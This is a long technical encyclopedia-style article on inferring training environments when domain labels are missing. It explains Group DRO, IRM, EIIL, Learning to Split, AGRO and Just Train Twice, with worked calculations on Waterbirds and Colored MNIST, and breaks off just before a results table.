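# Inferring training environments when domain labels are unavailable

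## What invariance methods need and what is missing

Environment inference is a family of machine learning techniques for dividing a training set into subsets when nobody has recorded a division. The subsets represent different conditions of data collection, such as different hospitals, or different kinds of example. Several training methods use such a division to keep a classifier from relying on patterns that hold in the training data but fail elsewhere. These methods require each example to have an input, a label, and a tag for the place, time or subpopulation it came from, but most datasets lack the tag. Since about 2020, researchers have proposed ways to compute the tag from the data. The main question about these techniques is whether they replace human knowledge of the domain or only move it to another stage of the work.

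Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, introduced the usual test case, a dataset called Waterbirds. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, and the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training data, 95% of the waterbirds appear against an ocean or lake and 95% of the landbirds against a forest. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. After ordinary training, a standard image network reached 97.3% average test accuracy, but only 60.0% on its worst combination of bird and background. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, repeated the experiment with somewhat different settings and reported accuracy for each combination. The network relied heavily on the background, scoring 99.3% for landbirds on land and 96.3% for waterbirds on water, but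 73.3% for landbirds on water and 72.6% for waterbirds on land.

In Waterbirds, the label is bird type, and the background is a spurious feature because it predicts the label in training but its relation to the label changes elsewhere. The bird's shape is an invariant feature because its relation to the label stays the same in every environment under consideration. An environment, which many papers call a domain, is a subset of the data drawn under one set of conditions, such as at one hospital. A group is a subset defined by the label together with an attribute, so Waterbirds has four groups. Worst-group accuracy is accuracy on the group where the model does worst. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2021) uses "domains", "environments" and "groups" interchangeably. This is common and causes some confusion, because the main methods do not accept the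 same kind of division.

Invariance also depends on which environments are available. If bird and habitat matched 95% of the time at every site in a collection, the background would count as invariant across those sites.

### Where the environment label enters

Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimization (ERM). Given n examples with inputs xᵢ and labels yᵢ, a model f, and a loss ℓ that measures the error of one prediction, ERM solves

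minimize over f: (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

This formula does not include environments. A model that relies on the background is penalized only on the roughly 5% of images where the bird and background don't match, so the average hardly changes.

Now let eᵢ be the environment of example i. The risk in environment e is

Rᵉ(f) = the average of ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) over the examples with eᵢ = e

The two methods below use the environment label only in the condition eᵢ = e, and neither needs it at test time.

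Group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO) replaces the average with a maximum:

minimize over f: the largest Rᵍ(f) over all groups g

The training algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues keeps one weight per group. At each step it draws an example and raises the weight of that example's group by a factor that grows with the loss. It then rescales the weights to sum to one and takes a gradient step multiplied by the group's weight, so groups with high loss dominate the updates.

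But group labels alone were not enough. A large network can fit every training image, so the worst-group loss that Group DRO minimizes is already close to zero. Under standard settings, Group DRO reached 76.9% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 41.1% on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, where ERM scored the same. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training after one pass through the data, Group DRO rose to 86.0% on Waterbirds, compared with 6.7% for ERM. Their best Waterbirds result, 91.4%, came from a search over settings in which they chose the stopping point by worst-group accuracy on validation images with group labels. So even in the fully labelled case, they used group labels both in the training objective and to choose the settings.

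Invariant risk minimization (IRM) has a different aim. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, look for a representation Φ, a function that turns the input into features, such that one and the same classifier on top of it is optimal in every environment. For the usual loss functions the optimal classifier is a conditional average, so the requirement becomes

E[y | Φ(x) = h, e₁] = E[y | Φ(x) = h, e₂]

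for every pair of environments and every feature value h that occurs in both. Given the features, in other words, the environment carries no further information about the average label.

*Invariant Risk Minimization* illustrated the invariance condition with Colored MNIST, a modification of the MNIST handwritten digits. The provisional label is 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for 5 to 9. A random 25% of labels are then flipped, so even a classifier that recognises every digit scores 75%. Each image is also coloured red or green, and the colour agrees with the label in 80% of cases in the first training environment, 90% in the second, and 10% in the test environment. ERM scored 87.4% in training and 17.1% at test, because colour is the better predictor in both training environments. The invariance condition rules colour out because the average label among red images is about 0.8 in one training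 environment and 0.9 in the other, whereas the digit predicts the label with 75% accuracy in both.

Imposing the condition exactly would mean solving an inner optimization problem for every environment, so Arjovsky and colleagues use a penalty in its place, known as IRMv1:

minimize over Φ: Σₑ ( Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · ‖∇w Rᵉ(w·Φ)‖² ), with the gradient taken at w = 1

Here Φ outputs the prediction, w is a dummy multiplier fixed at 1, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The gradient measures whether scaling the predictions up or down would lower an environment's loss. A classifier that uses only colour, with 85% confidence, is underconfident where colour is right 90% of the time and overconfident where it is right 80% of the time, so both gradients are nonzero and the penalty is positive. Both gradients are zero for a classifier that uses only the digit, with 75% confidence. IRM scored 66.9% on the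 Colored MNIST test environment, fairly close to the 73.0% of a model trained on grey images.

A representation that maps every input to the same value satisfies the invariance condition whenever the label is equally frequent in all environments, so the objective must keep the risk term. Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, observes that the condition only requires the mean of the label given the features to be the same in every environment. This is weaker than requiring the label and environment to be independent given the features, except for yes-or-no labels, where the two are equivalent. Patel also proves that more than one set of variables can satisfy the condition. The direct causes of the label do, and so does any larger set that adds only variables that are not effects of the label. For linear models, the guarantee of Arjovsky and colleagues requires at least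 d − r + d/r training environments, where d is the dimension of the input and r is the rank of the representation. They have no guarantee for nonlinear models, though two environments were enough on Colored MNIST.

Group DRO and IRM thus need different divisions of the data. Using the two Colored MNIST environments as groups in Group DRO does not discourage the model from relying on colour, because colour predicts the label better than the digit does in both. Group DRO needs one group for each combination of label and colour. IRM cannot use those groups because every example in a group has the same label, so the average label for a given value of the representation differs between groups unless the representation separates the classes perfectly.

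### Two goals

Researchers use these tools for two goals and often do not say which one they are pursuing. The first is generalizing to an unseen domain, such as a hospital that contributed no training data. Arjovsky and colleagues state this goal as minimizing the largest risk over all possible environments, including hypothetical ones. The second is protecting a rare group already in the training data. Group DRO is designed for this goal, since Sagawa and colleagues allow the test distribution to be any mixture of the training groups, but no other distribution. Liu and colleagues distinguish the two goals, calling the second "group robustness" and leaving domain generalization to future work.

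A linear example from Arjovsky and colleagues shows the difference. A variable x₁ causes y, and a second variable x₂ is an effect of y. A regression of y on both gives x₂ a weight of σ²/(σ²+1), where σ² is the noise variance of the environment. The weight is 0.91 when σ² is 10 and 0.95 when it is 20. Minimizing the worst risk over those two environments gives a predictor that does well for values in between but fails where σ² is small. The regression on x₁ alone has coefficient 1 in every environment and still works there. Evidence that a method protects rare groups is therefore weak evidence that it will work in a new domain. Invariance methods have seldom beaten ERM on that harder goal in careful comparisons.

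Colored MNIST involves both extrapolation and reweighting, which helps to explain why the two get mixed. Its test environment looks like an extrapolation because colour agrees with the label 10% of the time, far outside the training range of 80% to 90%. But colour depends on the digit only through the label, so the test environment is also a reweighting of the four label-by-colour groups in training. A method can therefore succeed by doing well on the minority groups, even if it can't extrapolate beyond the groups it was given.

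The other common benchmarks all concern rare groups. In CelebA, the label is blond or not blond and the spurious attribute is gender; 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether the first of two sentences entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Negation words such as "never" and "nothing" are associated with contradiction. The smallest of the six groups, entailment with a negation word, contains 1,521 of the 206,175 pairs. CivilComments contains online comments labeled toxic or not toxic, some of which mention one or more of eight demographic identities. Crossing identity with label gives 16 groups, which overlap because a comment can mention several identities. Liu and colleagues ran ERM on all four benchmarks and compared it with Group DRO, which uses group labels in training.

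| Dataset | Spurious attribute | ERM, average | ERM, worst group | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | background | 97.3% | 72.6% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | gender | 95.6% | 47.2% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | negation word | 82.4% | 67.9% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | identity mentioned | 92.6% | 57.4% | 69.9% |

Most inference methods score between the values in the last two columns, though neither value is quite fixed. ERM on Waterbirds gets 60.0%, 63.7% or 72.6% depending on the paper and the tuning, so differences of a few points between papers mean little. The hardest group is not always the smallest. On MultiNLI, for example, ERM does worst on neutral pairs with a negation word. On CivilComments, much of the difficulty seems to come from the rarity of the toxic label, since Liu and colleagues report that balancing the two labels does about as well as Group DRO.

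Sources also disagree about which group in Waterbirds is the smallest. Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Environments with XRM*, name landbirds on water, but they appear to have swapped the two classes. Liu and colleagues put waterbirds at 23% of the training images, or about 1,100, and 5% of that is about 55, which agrees with the original count of 56 waterbirds on land.

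### Why the labels are missing

The plainest reason domain labels are missing is cost. To annotate CivilComments for Group DRO, someone has to read each comment and mark every identity it mentions. Privacy is another reason, and Creager and colleagues point to cases where the law or the setting makes it impossible to collect a sensitive attribute. They add that even with abundant metadata, it can be unclear what should define the environments. A medical image, for example, may come with a device number, a department and a hospital, any of which could be used.

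Dataset creators sometimes discard information about training environments. The original handwriting collection behind MNIST came from different writers under different conditions, but MNIST's creators shuffled it so that the training and test sets would contain similar mixes of writers. Arjovsky and colleagues object that shuffling destroys the information needed to distinguish stable patterns from spurious ones. When the two training environments of their benchmark, Colored MNIST, are pooled, colour agrees with the label between 80% and 90% of the time, while the digit agrees with it 75% of the time. Nothing in the pooled data indicates that colour is the feature to discard, and theorists have since stated this limit as an impossibility theorem.

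The hardest attribute to handle is one that nobody thought to record. People can label groups only if someone already suspects the spurious correlation, and Liu and colleagues concede that this applies even to the small annotated validation set their own method uses. Pezeshki and colleagues argue that the patterns that mislead a network may be invisible to people, so human annotation could miss them whatever the budget. When someone does suspect an attribute, an approximate version of it can still help considerably. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues gave Group DRO the attribute "wearing lipstick" in place of gender, together with four irrelevant attributes, for a total of 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy on the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the correct attribute and 37.8% for ERM.

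### The common pipeline

Most methods that infer the division follow the same four steps.

1. Train a reference model, usually by ERM, and usually under some restraint such as early stopping.
2. Infer a partition of the training set from that model's predictions, errors or internal features.
3. Train a second model on the partition with a robust method: Group DRO, IRM, or simply more weight on some of the examples.
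4. Select the hyperparameters of both stages, including the point at which the reference model stops.

The first two steps exploit the weakness of ERM. If the reference model on Waterbirds learned only the background, it would misclassify waterbirds on land and landbirds on water, so its errors would identify the two minority groups without any background labels. Real reference models rarely learn only the background. A model that trains for too long also fits the minority images, so the errors disappear, and one that learns a mixture of shape and background produces a partition that mixes them too.

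Step four needs a score for comparing candidate models. The obvious choice is worst-group accuracy on held-out data, but computing it requires the true groups. Liu and colleagues accept this and annotate a validation set much smaller than the training set. Pezeshki and colleagues object that this defeats the purpose, since the validation labels contain the information the method is supposed to discover. Waterbirds makes this step easier than it would be in practice, because Sagawa and colleagues split each bird type evenly between land and water backgrounds in the validation set. They could do this only because they had made the images. They warn that tuning for the worst group would probably be harder and noisier with a validation set as skewed as the training data.

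## Choosing the partition that most violates invariance

IRM takes the environments as given and looks for a representation that satisfies the invariance condition across them. Environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL), which Creager and colleagues proposed, instead keeps a trained model fixed and looks for the division of the data on which that model most violates the condition. If the model relies on the background in Waterbirds, this division should separate the images where bird and background match from those where they clash. A second model, trained to be invariant across the two groups, then has to rely on something other than the background.

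### The procedure

EIIL starts from a reference model Φ̃, which Creager and colleagues train by ERM on the pooled data and then freeze. Each training example i receives a probability qᵢ(1) of belonging to environment 1, and the remainder, qᵢ(2) = 1 − qᵢ(1), is its probability of belonging to environment 2. These soft assignments replace the condition eᵢ = e in the risk of an environment:

R̃ᵉ(w) = (1/N) Σᵢ qᵢ(e) · ℓ(w·Φ̃(xᵢ), yᵢ)

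Here N is the number of training examples and w is the dummy multiplier from IRMv1. The algorithm then chooses q to make the IRMv1 penalty as large as possible:

maximize over q: Σₑ ‖∇w R̃ᵉ(w)‖, with the gradient taken at w = 1

Hard assignments would require a search over 2ᴺ divisions. Probabilities make the objective differentiable, so gradient ascent can maximize it. On Colored MNIST, Creager and colleagues started from random values of q and took 10,000 steps. The algorithm then samples each example's environment from q to get a hard partition, and trains a new model from scratch on that partition with IRM or Group DRO.

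The objective leaves out IRM's risk term because this stage aims only to violate invariance. The search also takes little compute because the reference model's outputs stay fixed. On Waterbirds, training the reference model and searching for the partition together added about 0.4% to Group DRO's running time.

In this version, q is a list of N numbers, not a function of the image. Two nearly identical images can therefore end up in different environments, and q provides no rule for assigning a new image to an environment.

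### When the worst partition is the right one

Creager and colleagues justify the search with Proposition 1, which covers a simplified case where the label y, a spurious feature z and an invariant feature v are all binary. They measure the violation as the gap between the two environments' average labels among examples with the same reference output. The gap is 0 when the invariance condition holds and 1 at most.

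In one half of the proposition, the reference model is fixed and uses only z. A partition that maximally violates invariance then puts every example with y = z in one environment and every example with y ≠ z in the other. Among examples with z = 1, the label is always 1 in the first environment and always 0 in the second, and the reverse holds for z = 0. The gap is therefore 1 for both values of z.

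The other half holds the environments fixed. If they differ in how often y agrees with z, a model that uses only z violates invariance maximally. Creager and colleagues state this for any difference in agreement, but their proof covers only the extreme case where y and z always agree in one environment and always disagree in the other.

Both halves of the proposition concern a model that has learned only the spurious feature. Creager and colleagues offer no guarantee when ERM learns a mixture of the two features, and EIIL does badly when ERM learns mainly the invariant one. The proposition also doesn't rule out other partitions that violate invariance just as much, and at least one exists on Colored MNIST.

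### A calculation on Colored MNIST

The numbers here are calculated from the dataset's known proportions, not measured in an experiment. In the pooled training data, colour agrees with the label 85% of the time. A reference model that uses only colour should predict with 85% confidence, or a logit (the logarithm of the odds) of ln(0.85/0.15) ≈ 1.73.

For an example where colour is right, the derivative of the loss with respect to w is −1.73 × 0.15 ≈ −0.26, so a larger multiplier would lower the loss. Where colour is wrong, the derivative is 1.73 × 0.85 ≈ +1.47. Over the pooled data these cancel, because 0.85 × 0.26 and 0.15 × 1.47 both come to about 0.221. The penalty depends on how a partition breaks up this cancellation:

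- **Agreement split.** One environment has all the examples where colour is right, and the other has all the examples where it is wrong. Nothing cancels, and the gradient has size 0.221 in each.
- **Given environments.** Colour is right 80% of the time in one half of the data and 90% in the other. Most of the terms still cancel, leaving 0.5 × (0.20 × 1.47 − 0.80 × 0.26) ≈ 0.043 in the first half and the same size with the opposite sign in the second.
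- **Label split.** One environment has all the examples with label 1 and the other all those with label 0. Colour is right 85% of the time for each label, so the terms cancel completely and both gradients are 0.

| Partition | Gradient in each environment | Gap for the colour model | Average label for digits 5–9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given environments | 0.043 | 0.1 | 0.75 and 0.75 |
| Agreement split | 0.221 | 1 | 0.75 and 0.75 |
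| Label split | 0 | 1 | 1 and 0 |

Creager and colleagues calculate the gaps of 0.1 and 1 for the first two rows and use them to argue that the given environments are a weak signal for learning to ignore colour. The label split also has a gap of 1, because among red images the average label is 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, as in the agreement split.

The last column shows why this tie matters. Sorting examples by whether colour and label agree doesn't disturb the relation between digit and label, because colour depends on the digit only through the label. Shape remains 75% predictive in both environments, while colour is always right in one and always wrong in the other. Shape therefore satisfies the invariance condition and colour violates it. The label split has the same defect for IRM as Group DRO's groups. Each environment contains only one label, so shape violates the condition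 as badly as colour does. IRMv1 wouldn't help on the label split either, because its penalty is zero for the colour classifier and training would settle on colour again.

The gradient calculation generalizes to any two-class reference model with a single output. The derivative is negative for every example the model classifies correctly and positive for every example it misclassifies. The sum of the two gradient sizes is therefore largest when one environment contains all the negative terms and the other contains all the positive terms. So in this case, separating the reference model's correct predictions from its errors exactly maximizes EIIL's objective, and Just Train Twice uses this same division directly. This result depends on dividing by N, as EIIL's formula does. Dividing by each environment's own size would favor isolating a few extreme errors in a tiny environment.

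### The binning shortcut

Gradient ascent over q converges slowly on large datasets, so Creager and colleagues also give a shortcut. They sort the examples into bins by the reference model's output, such as its confidence. Within each bin, they assign the examples with one label to environment 1 and those with the other label to environment 2. This makes the two environments' average labels differ as much as possible in every bin.

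The shortcut's criterion squares the difference within each bin, so swapping the two environments inside one bin leaves the score unchanged. With B bins, 2ᴮ⁻¹ partitions tie for the maximum. A colour-only model on Colored MNIST has two bins, red and green, so the agreement split and the label split tie. Taken literally, the rule of sending all examples with one label to the same environment gives the label split. Creager and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that several optima exist.

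They also argue that a partition that maximizes the binned criterion maximizes the softened IRMv1 penalty. The label split is a counterexample, since it has the highest binned score but a penalty of zero. The error is in a step of their proof that squares each bin's contribution before adding the bins together. The actual penalty adds up all the examples before squaring, so the contributions of the red and green images can cancel.

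The problem didn't arise in this form in the experiments by Creager and colleagues. The reference model on Colored MNIST was so confident that only two bins contained any examples, and they report that the shortcut amounted to separating the model's errors from its correct predictions. IRM reached 69.0% test accuracy with that partition, about the same as with gradient ascent.

### The 2021 results

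Creager and colleagues tested EIIL on four main datasets. The fourth, Adult-Confounded, is their variant of a dataset of 48,842 US census records used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000.

| Dataset and measure | ERM | EIIL | Method with given environments or groups | Source of the settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, test accuracy | 13.8% | 68.4% | 65.5% (IRM) | published IRM defaults |
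| Waterbirds, worst group | 60.3% | 78.7% | 84.6% (Group DRO) | published Group DRO settings, tuned with validation data |
| CivilComments, worst group | 61.6% | 67.0% | 69.8% (Group DRO) | worst-group validation accuracy |
| Adult-Confounded, test accuracy | 31.1% | 78.8% | not reported | up to 20 test-set evaluations per method |

The Colored MNIST result is the most surprising, because EIIL beat IRM without the environment labels that IRM had. This may be possible because, as calculated above, the given environments differ only slightly in how well colour predicts the label, while the inferred ones differ completely. But the margin is only 2.9 points, with standard deviations of 2.7 and 2.3 over ten runs. *Continual Invariant Risk Minimization* (2023) reports a smaller difference on the same benchmark, with IRM reaching 68.0% on inferred environments and 67.5% on the given ones. It seems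 safer to conclude only that inferred environments work as well as the given ones here.

EIIL had a larger advantage in a synthetic regression where the invariant feature causes the target and the target causes the spurious feature. The squared error of the coefficients on the invariant feature was 0.148 for EIIL, 0.666 for IRM with the given environments and 0.827 for ERM. ERM relied on the spurious feature because that feature was the less noisy predictor, so the reference model had the bias that EIIL needs.

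On Waterbirds, one inferred environment contained most of the landbirds on water and waterbirds on land. Group DRO then trained on two groups instead of the usual four. Two groups are enough to penalize reliance on the background, since a classifier that relies on it would fail on nearly everything in that environment. However, Group DRO could not upweight the 56 waterbirds on land separately, because they shared the environment with 184 landbirds on water. This may explain some of the remaining gap to Group DRO with the true groups.

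The reference model for Waterbirds trained for only one pass through the data. Creager and colleagues found that EIIL did worse when the reference model trained longer, and they suspect this is because a network learns the background early and the bird later.

On CivilComments, Creager and colleagues used worst-group validation accuracy to tune every method, including the settings of EIIL's reference model. The selected reference model was a constant classifier, which gives every comment the same prediction. Its errors were all the comments of the other class, so the inferred environments were the class labels, and EIIL reduced to Group DRO on toxic and non-toxic comments. The improvement from 61.6% to 67.0% shows that balancing the classes helps on this dataset, which Liu and colleagues also found, but it isn't evidence that EIIL discovered anything about the identities mentioned in the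 comments.

Adult-Confounded has four subgroups, defined by sex and by whether the person is recorded as Black. Creager and colleagues resampled the data so that 94% of men and 6% of women in training had high incomes, in both racial categories, and reversed the proportions at test. A model that used only sex would be 94% accurate in training and 6% accurate at test. EIIL's test accuracy of 78.8% is far above ERM's, but Creager and colleagues chose the best of up to 20 settings for each method using the test distribution, which they acknowledge would be impossible in a real application.

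They also ran an ablation on this dataset that separates two effects of the partition. IRM gives both environments equal weight whatever their size, so examples in the smaller one count for more. With this reweighting but no invariance penalty, test accuracy was 69.2%, compared with 79.8% for full EIIL in the same experiment. IRM on randomly chosen environments scored 17.6%. Most of the gain over ERM thus came from giving more weight to the right examples, and the penalty added about ten points. Reweighting also has an effect of its own with the agreement split on Colored MNIST. If the two sides count equally, colour agrees with the label exactly half the time, so it is useless as a predictor even without a penalty.

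### Learning to Split

*Learning to Split for Automatic Bias Detection* (Bao and Barzilay, 2022) presents an algorithm that instead divides a dataset into a training part and a testing part so that a model trained on the first fails on the second. If such a division exists, the testing part probably contains underrepresented examples.

The algorithm alternates between two networks:

1. The Splitter reads an example's input and label and outputs the probability of putting it in the training part. At the start it splits at random.
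2. The Predictor starts afresh and learns the task from the training part by ERM. It stops early, using a third of the training part that the algorithm holds out for this purpose.
3. The Predictor classifies the testing part, and the algorithm records which answers are right.
4. The Splitter learns to move the correctly predicted examples into the training part and to leave the errors in the testing part. The cycle then repeats until the Predictor's performance stops getting worse.

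Without further restrictions the Splitter could succeed trivially, for example by putting all the positive examples in one part and all the negative ones in the other. Bao and Barzilay therefore add two penalties to its loss. Writing z = 1 for the training part and z = 0 for the testing part, and KL for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, these are

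Ω₁ = KL( P(z) ‖ Bernoulli(0.75) )

Ω₂ = KL( P(y | z = 1) ‖ P(y) ) + KL( P(y | z = 0) ‖ P(y) )

Ω₁ keeps about three quarters of the data in the training part, and Ω₂ keeps the label proportions similar in both parts. On Colored MNIST, Ω₂ breaks the tie between the label split and the agreement split. With balanced labels, it is zero for the agreement split and reaches its maximum of 2 ln 2 ≈ 1.39 for the label split.

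The algorithm also differs from EIIL in using a network, the Splitter, to assign examples, so similar inputs tend to get similar assignments and the Splitter can also divide new data. Another difference is that it tests the Predictor on examples outside its training part, so a model that has memorized its training data still produces useful errors. However, it must train a new Predictor in every cycle, and Bao and Barzilay report that the procedure usually takes up to 50 cycles.

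The resulting splits were very hard. On MultiNLI, a standard language model scored 79.4% on the testing part of a random split. On the learned split, it scored 93.6% on held-out examples from the training part but only 27.8% on the testing part. Most pairs with negation words in the training part were contradictions, while most of those in the testing part were not. The algorithm had found the dataset's known spurious feature without being told about it. The split of Tox21, a collection of chemical compounds, was also suggestive. The training part received 58% of the compounds with the target property, but only 17% of those that were also active in a separate test called ATAD5.

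Bao and Barzilay then combined each of the two parts with each label to form groups for Group DRO. They chose settings by worst-group accuracy on validation data that the Splitter had divided, so they used no true groups in training or validation. They included EIIL, under the same restriction, in their comparison of worst-group accuracy.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
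| ERM | 64.8% | 41.1% | 60.4% |
| EIIL | 64.5% | 41.7% | 64.7% |
| Learning to Split with Group DRO | 86.1% | 83.3% | 72.1% |
| Group DRO with true groups | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% |

Without group labels for the validation data, EIIL's advantage over ERM disappears on Waterbirds and almost disappears on CelebA. Learning to Split keeps most of the benefit of using the true groups. On Waterbirds, however, Bao and Barzilay trained the Splitter on the official training and validation images together. Because backgrounds are balanced in the validation images, adding them raises the share of images with a mismatched background from 5% to about 14%, by calculation. The Splitter never saw the background labels, but its data had been partly balanced using them. The gain over ERM was even larger on CelebA, where the data was not constructed this way.

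Bao and Barzilay describe two situations in which their method fails. If a dataset contains no examples that break the spurious correlation, no split can reveal it. If some labels are wrong, the hardest split may just separate correct labels from wrong ones. When they corrupted 10% or 20% of the labels in MNIST, the Splitter put more than 99% of the mislabeled examples in the testing part. Group DRO on that partition would push the model to memorize the wrong labels. EIIL has the same weakness, since wrong labels also look like errors of its reference model.

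### Training the partition and the model together

EIIL infers its partition once and keeps it fixed. Creager and colleagues also tried alternately updating the partition and the model, but saw no benefit. Paranjape, Dasigi and colleagues (2022) had more success with *AGRO*, a version of this idea built on Group DRO. It trains a second network, the grouper, which assigns each example a probability of belonging to each of several groups. The task model minimizes its loss on the worst groups, and the grouper then changes the groups to maximize that loss.

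The grouper takes as input the example's label, its features from a pretrained network, and the features and predictions of ERM models that did not train on that example. If the grouper is initialized at random, it can put every example in the same group, which reduces training to ERM. To avoid this, Paranjape and colleagues initialize it with clusters that an existing error-analysis method finds in the features and errors. In an ablation on MultiNLI, adversarially training the grouper raised worst-group accuracy to 79.2%, from 76.8% with the clusters alone.

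Paranjape and colleagues selected their models by performance on the groups they had discovered. On contradictions with negation words in MultiNLI, AGRO scored 82.3%, compared with 75.8% for ERM and 84.2% for Group DRO with known groups. On blond men in CelebA, AGRO scored 69.2%, compared with 39.6% for ERM and 86.8% for Group DRO. To test whether people could recognize the groups, they showed annotators four members of a group and two further examples. The annotators picked the example that belonged 70.1% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

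The same experiments also include a less favourable result for EIIL. With a stronger pretrained image network, ERM reached 90.2% on waterbirds on land, while EIIL scored 78.8%. A good reference model makes few errors that reflect the background, so EIIL has less to exploit, and a partition based on the remaining errors can do harm. The comparisons on larger datasets are harder to interpret. Paranjape and colleagues say that EIIL works only for two classes and scales poorly, and on those datasets they used the class labels as its groups. EIIL also ended up with the class labels as groups on CivilComments in 2021, but as a result of tuning, not because the method is defined that way. Bao and Barzilay also report EIIL results on MultiNLI, which has three classes.

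An adversary can also assign the missing group labels when some are already known. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) describes a method that softly assigns examples without group labels to groups in the way that is worst for the model, subject to constraints on the groups' overall proportions. High-loss examples then tend to go to groups that are rare and already carry a high weight. The constraints rely on rough knowledge of group sizes, which EIIL doesn't have.

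*Environment Inference for Learning Generalizable Dynamical System* (2025) assigns recorded trajectories to environments so as to minimize the model's loss, rather than looking for the worst case as EIIL does. Its purpose is to model several physical systems, so it helps to group trajectories that obey the same law, which are easy to fit jointly. EIIL looks for the worst case because exposing a spurious feature requires groups on which a single model behaves differently.

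In *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery*, Matymov, Tran and Filippone (2025) point out that the problem is circular, because identifying a spurious correlation requires environments, but defining good environments requires knowing which correlations are spurious. Their method learns a distribution over transformations of the data, such as rotations or changes in the strength of a correlation, and treats each transformation as an environment. Someone still has to choose the family of transformations. EIIL avoids the circularity by assuming instead that whatever ERM learns most readily should be removed.

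### Fairness without demographic labels

The idea of searching for the worst partition came partly from research on algorithmic fairness, where the missing labels are attributes such as race or sex. Creager and colleagues connect fairness to invariant learning through a criterion called group sufficiency. A risk score satisfies it if, among people with the same score, the outcome is equally common in every demographic group. This is IRM's invariance condition with the score as the representation and the demographic groups as environments.

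Fairness researchers had already tried to meet such criteria without knowing the groups. Creager and colleagues describe multicalibration, which requires a score to be accurate on average within every group that an efficient computation can identify. Checking all those groups takes a lot of computation, so later work relaxed the requirement and used an auxiliary model to search for groups where the classifier does badly. Creager and colleagues consider Adversarially Reweighted Learning (ARL) the method most closely related to EIIL. ARL trains an adversary that gives each example a weight, and the classifier minimizes the weighted loss.

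ARL gives more weight to examples with high loss, whereas EIIL searches for environments that differ in how predictions relate to labels. On Adult-Confounded, test accuracy was 61.3% for ARL and 78.8% for EIIL. On Colored MNIST, ARL reached only 20.7%. Creager and colleagues designed both comparisons around a reversed correlation, the kind of shift EIIL targets, and they regard the methods as complementary. Paranjape and colleagues prefer groups to individual weights because people can examine a group afterwards and look for a pattern in the errors.

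On the Adult-Confounded training data, EIIL's scores were also more consistent across the four demographic subgroups than ARL's, though some differences remained. That result depends on how Creager and colleagues built the dataset, with sex as the dominant spurious feature. The worst partition for a model need not correspond to any demographic group, and it may miss a group that suffers from moderate errors. Creager and colleagues warn that algorithms may be unable to undo unfairness in how people defined the task or collected the data. EIIL measures its violations against the recorded labels, so it cannot detect a bias that affects those labels in the same way throughout the data.

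## Upweighting the examples a first model gets wrong

Just Train Twice (JTT), which Liu and colleagues developed at about the same time as EIIL, works directly from the reference model's errors, without a search for a partition or an invariance penalty:

1. Train a reference model by ERM for T steps.
2. Collect its error set E, the training examples it misclassifies.
3. Build a new training set that contains each example in E λ times and every other example once.
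4. Train the final model on this set by ERM.

Repeating an example λ times multiplies its loss by λ, so the final model solves

minimize over f: λ · Σ_{i in E} ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + Σ_{i not in E} ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

With λ = 1, this is ordinary ERM. Neither training stage uses group labels, but Liu and colleagues used a group-labelled validation set to choose T, λ and the other settings. The gains disappear without that set.

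### Why the errors fall in rare groups

In Waterbirds, images where bird and background match outnumber the conflicting ones by 19 to 1. Early in training, the matching images dominate the gradient and push the network towards using the background. Once the network classifies them confidently, their gradients shrink, and most of the remaining gradient comes from the conflicting images. The network can then lower its loss by learning the bird's shape or by memorizing individual images. If training stops before this happens, or if strong regularization prevents it, most of the misclassified images are conflicting ones. A network that trains for long enough fits every image, which leaves no errors to upweight.

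Nam, Cha and colleagues observed this sequence in *Learning from Failure* (2020), using coloured digits and photographs with artificial corruptions. The loss on images whose label agreed with the spurious feature soon fell close to zero. The loss on images whose label conflicted with it rose at first and fell only after the network had fitted the others.

They also found that this depends on which feature is easier to learn. Their version of Colored MNIST assigns each of the ten digits its own colour, and 99% of the training images follow this pairing. A network trained to recognize the digit scored 50.3% on test images where colour and digit were unrelated, compared with 96.4% after training on unbiased data. But a network trained to recognize the colour scored 99.97%, so the equally strong correlation with the digit did no harm. A reference model's errors can therefore expose a spurious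 feature only if the network learns it before the intended one.

Training for fewer steps is only one way to limit how closely the reference model fits the training data. On CelebA, JTT's tuned reference model trained for one epoch (one pass through the data). On Waterbirds, it trained for 60 epochs, but with a very low learning rate and a strong penalty on large weights.

### A worked example

In 240 of the 4,795 Waterbirds training images, the bird doesn't match its background. Suppose the reference model misclassifies 200 of these and 100 of the others. If misclassified images get a weight of λ = 20 and the rest get a weight of 1, the mismatched images have a total weight of 200 × 20 + 40 = 4,040, and the others have 100 × 20 + 4,455 = 6,455. The mismatched images' share of the training weight rises from 5% to 4,040 / 10,495, or about 38%.

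Other reference models would produce very different shares with the same λ:

| Reference model | Conflicting images missed | Other images missed | Conflicting share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses at random | 120 | 2,278 | 5% |
| Mostly uses the background | 200 | 100 | 38% |
| Uses only the background | 240 | 0 | 51% |
| Has nearly memorized the data | 10 | 0 | 9% |

A larger λ can't fully make up for a poor error set. In the second row, the conflicting share approaches 67% as λ grows, because 200 of the 300 errors are conflicting images. If the error set is empty, λ has no effect.

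### Results on four datasets

Liu and colleagues compared JTT with ERM, Group DRO and two other methods that use no group labels in training: CVaR DRO and Learning from Failure (LfF). They tuned every method on group-labelled validation data. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

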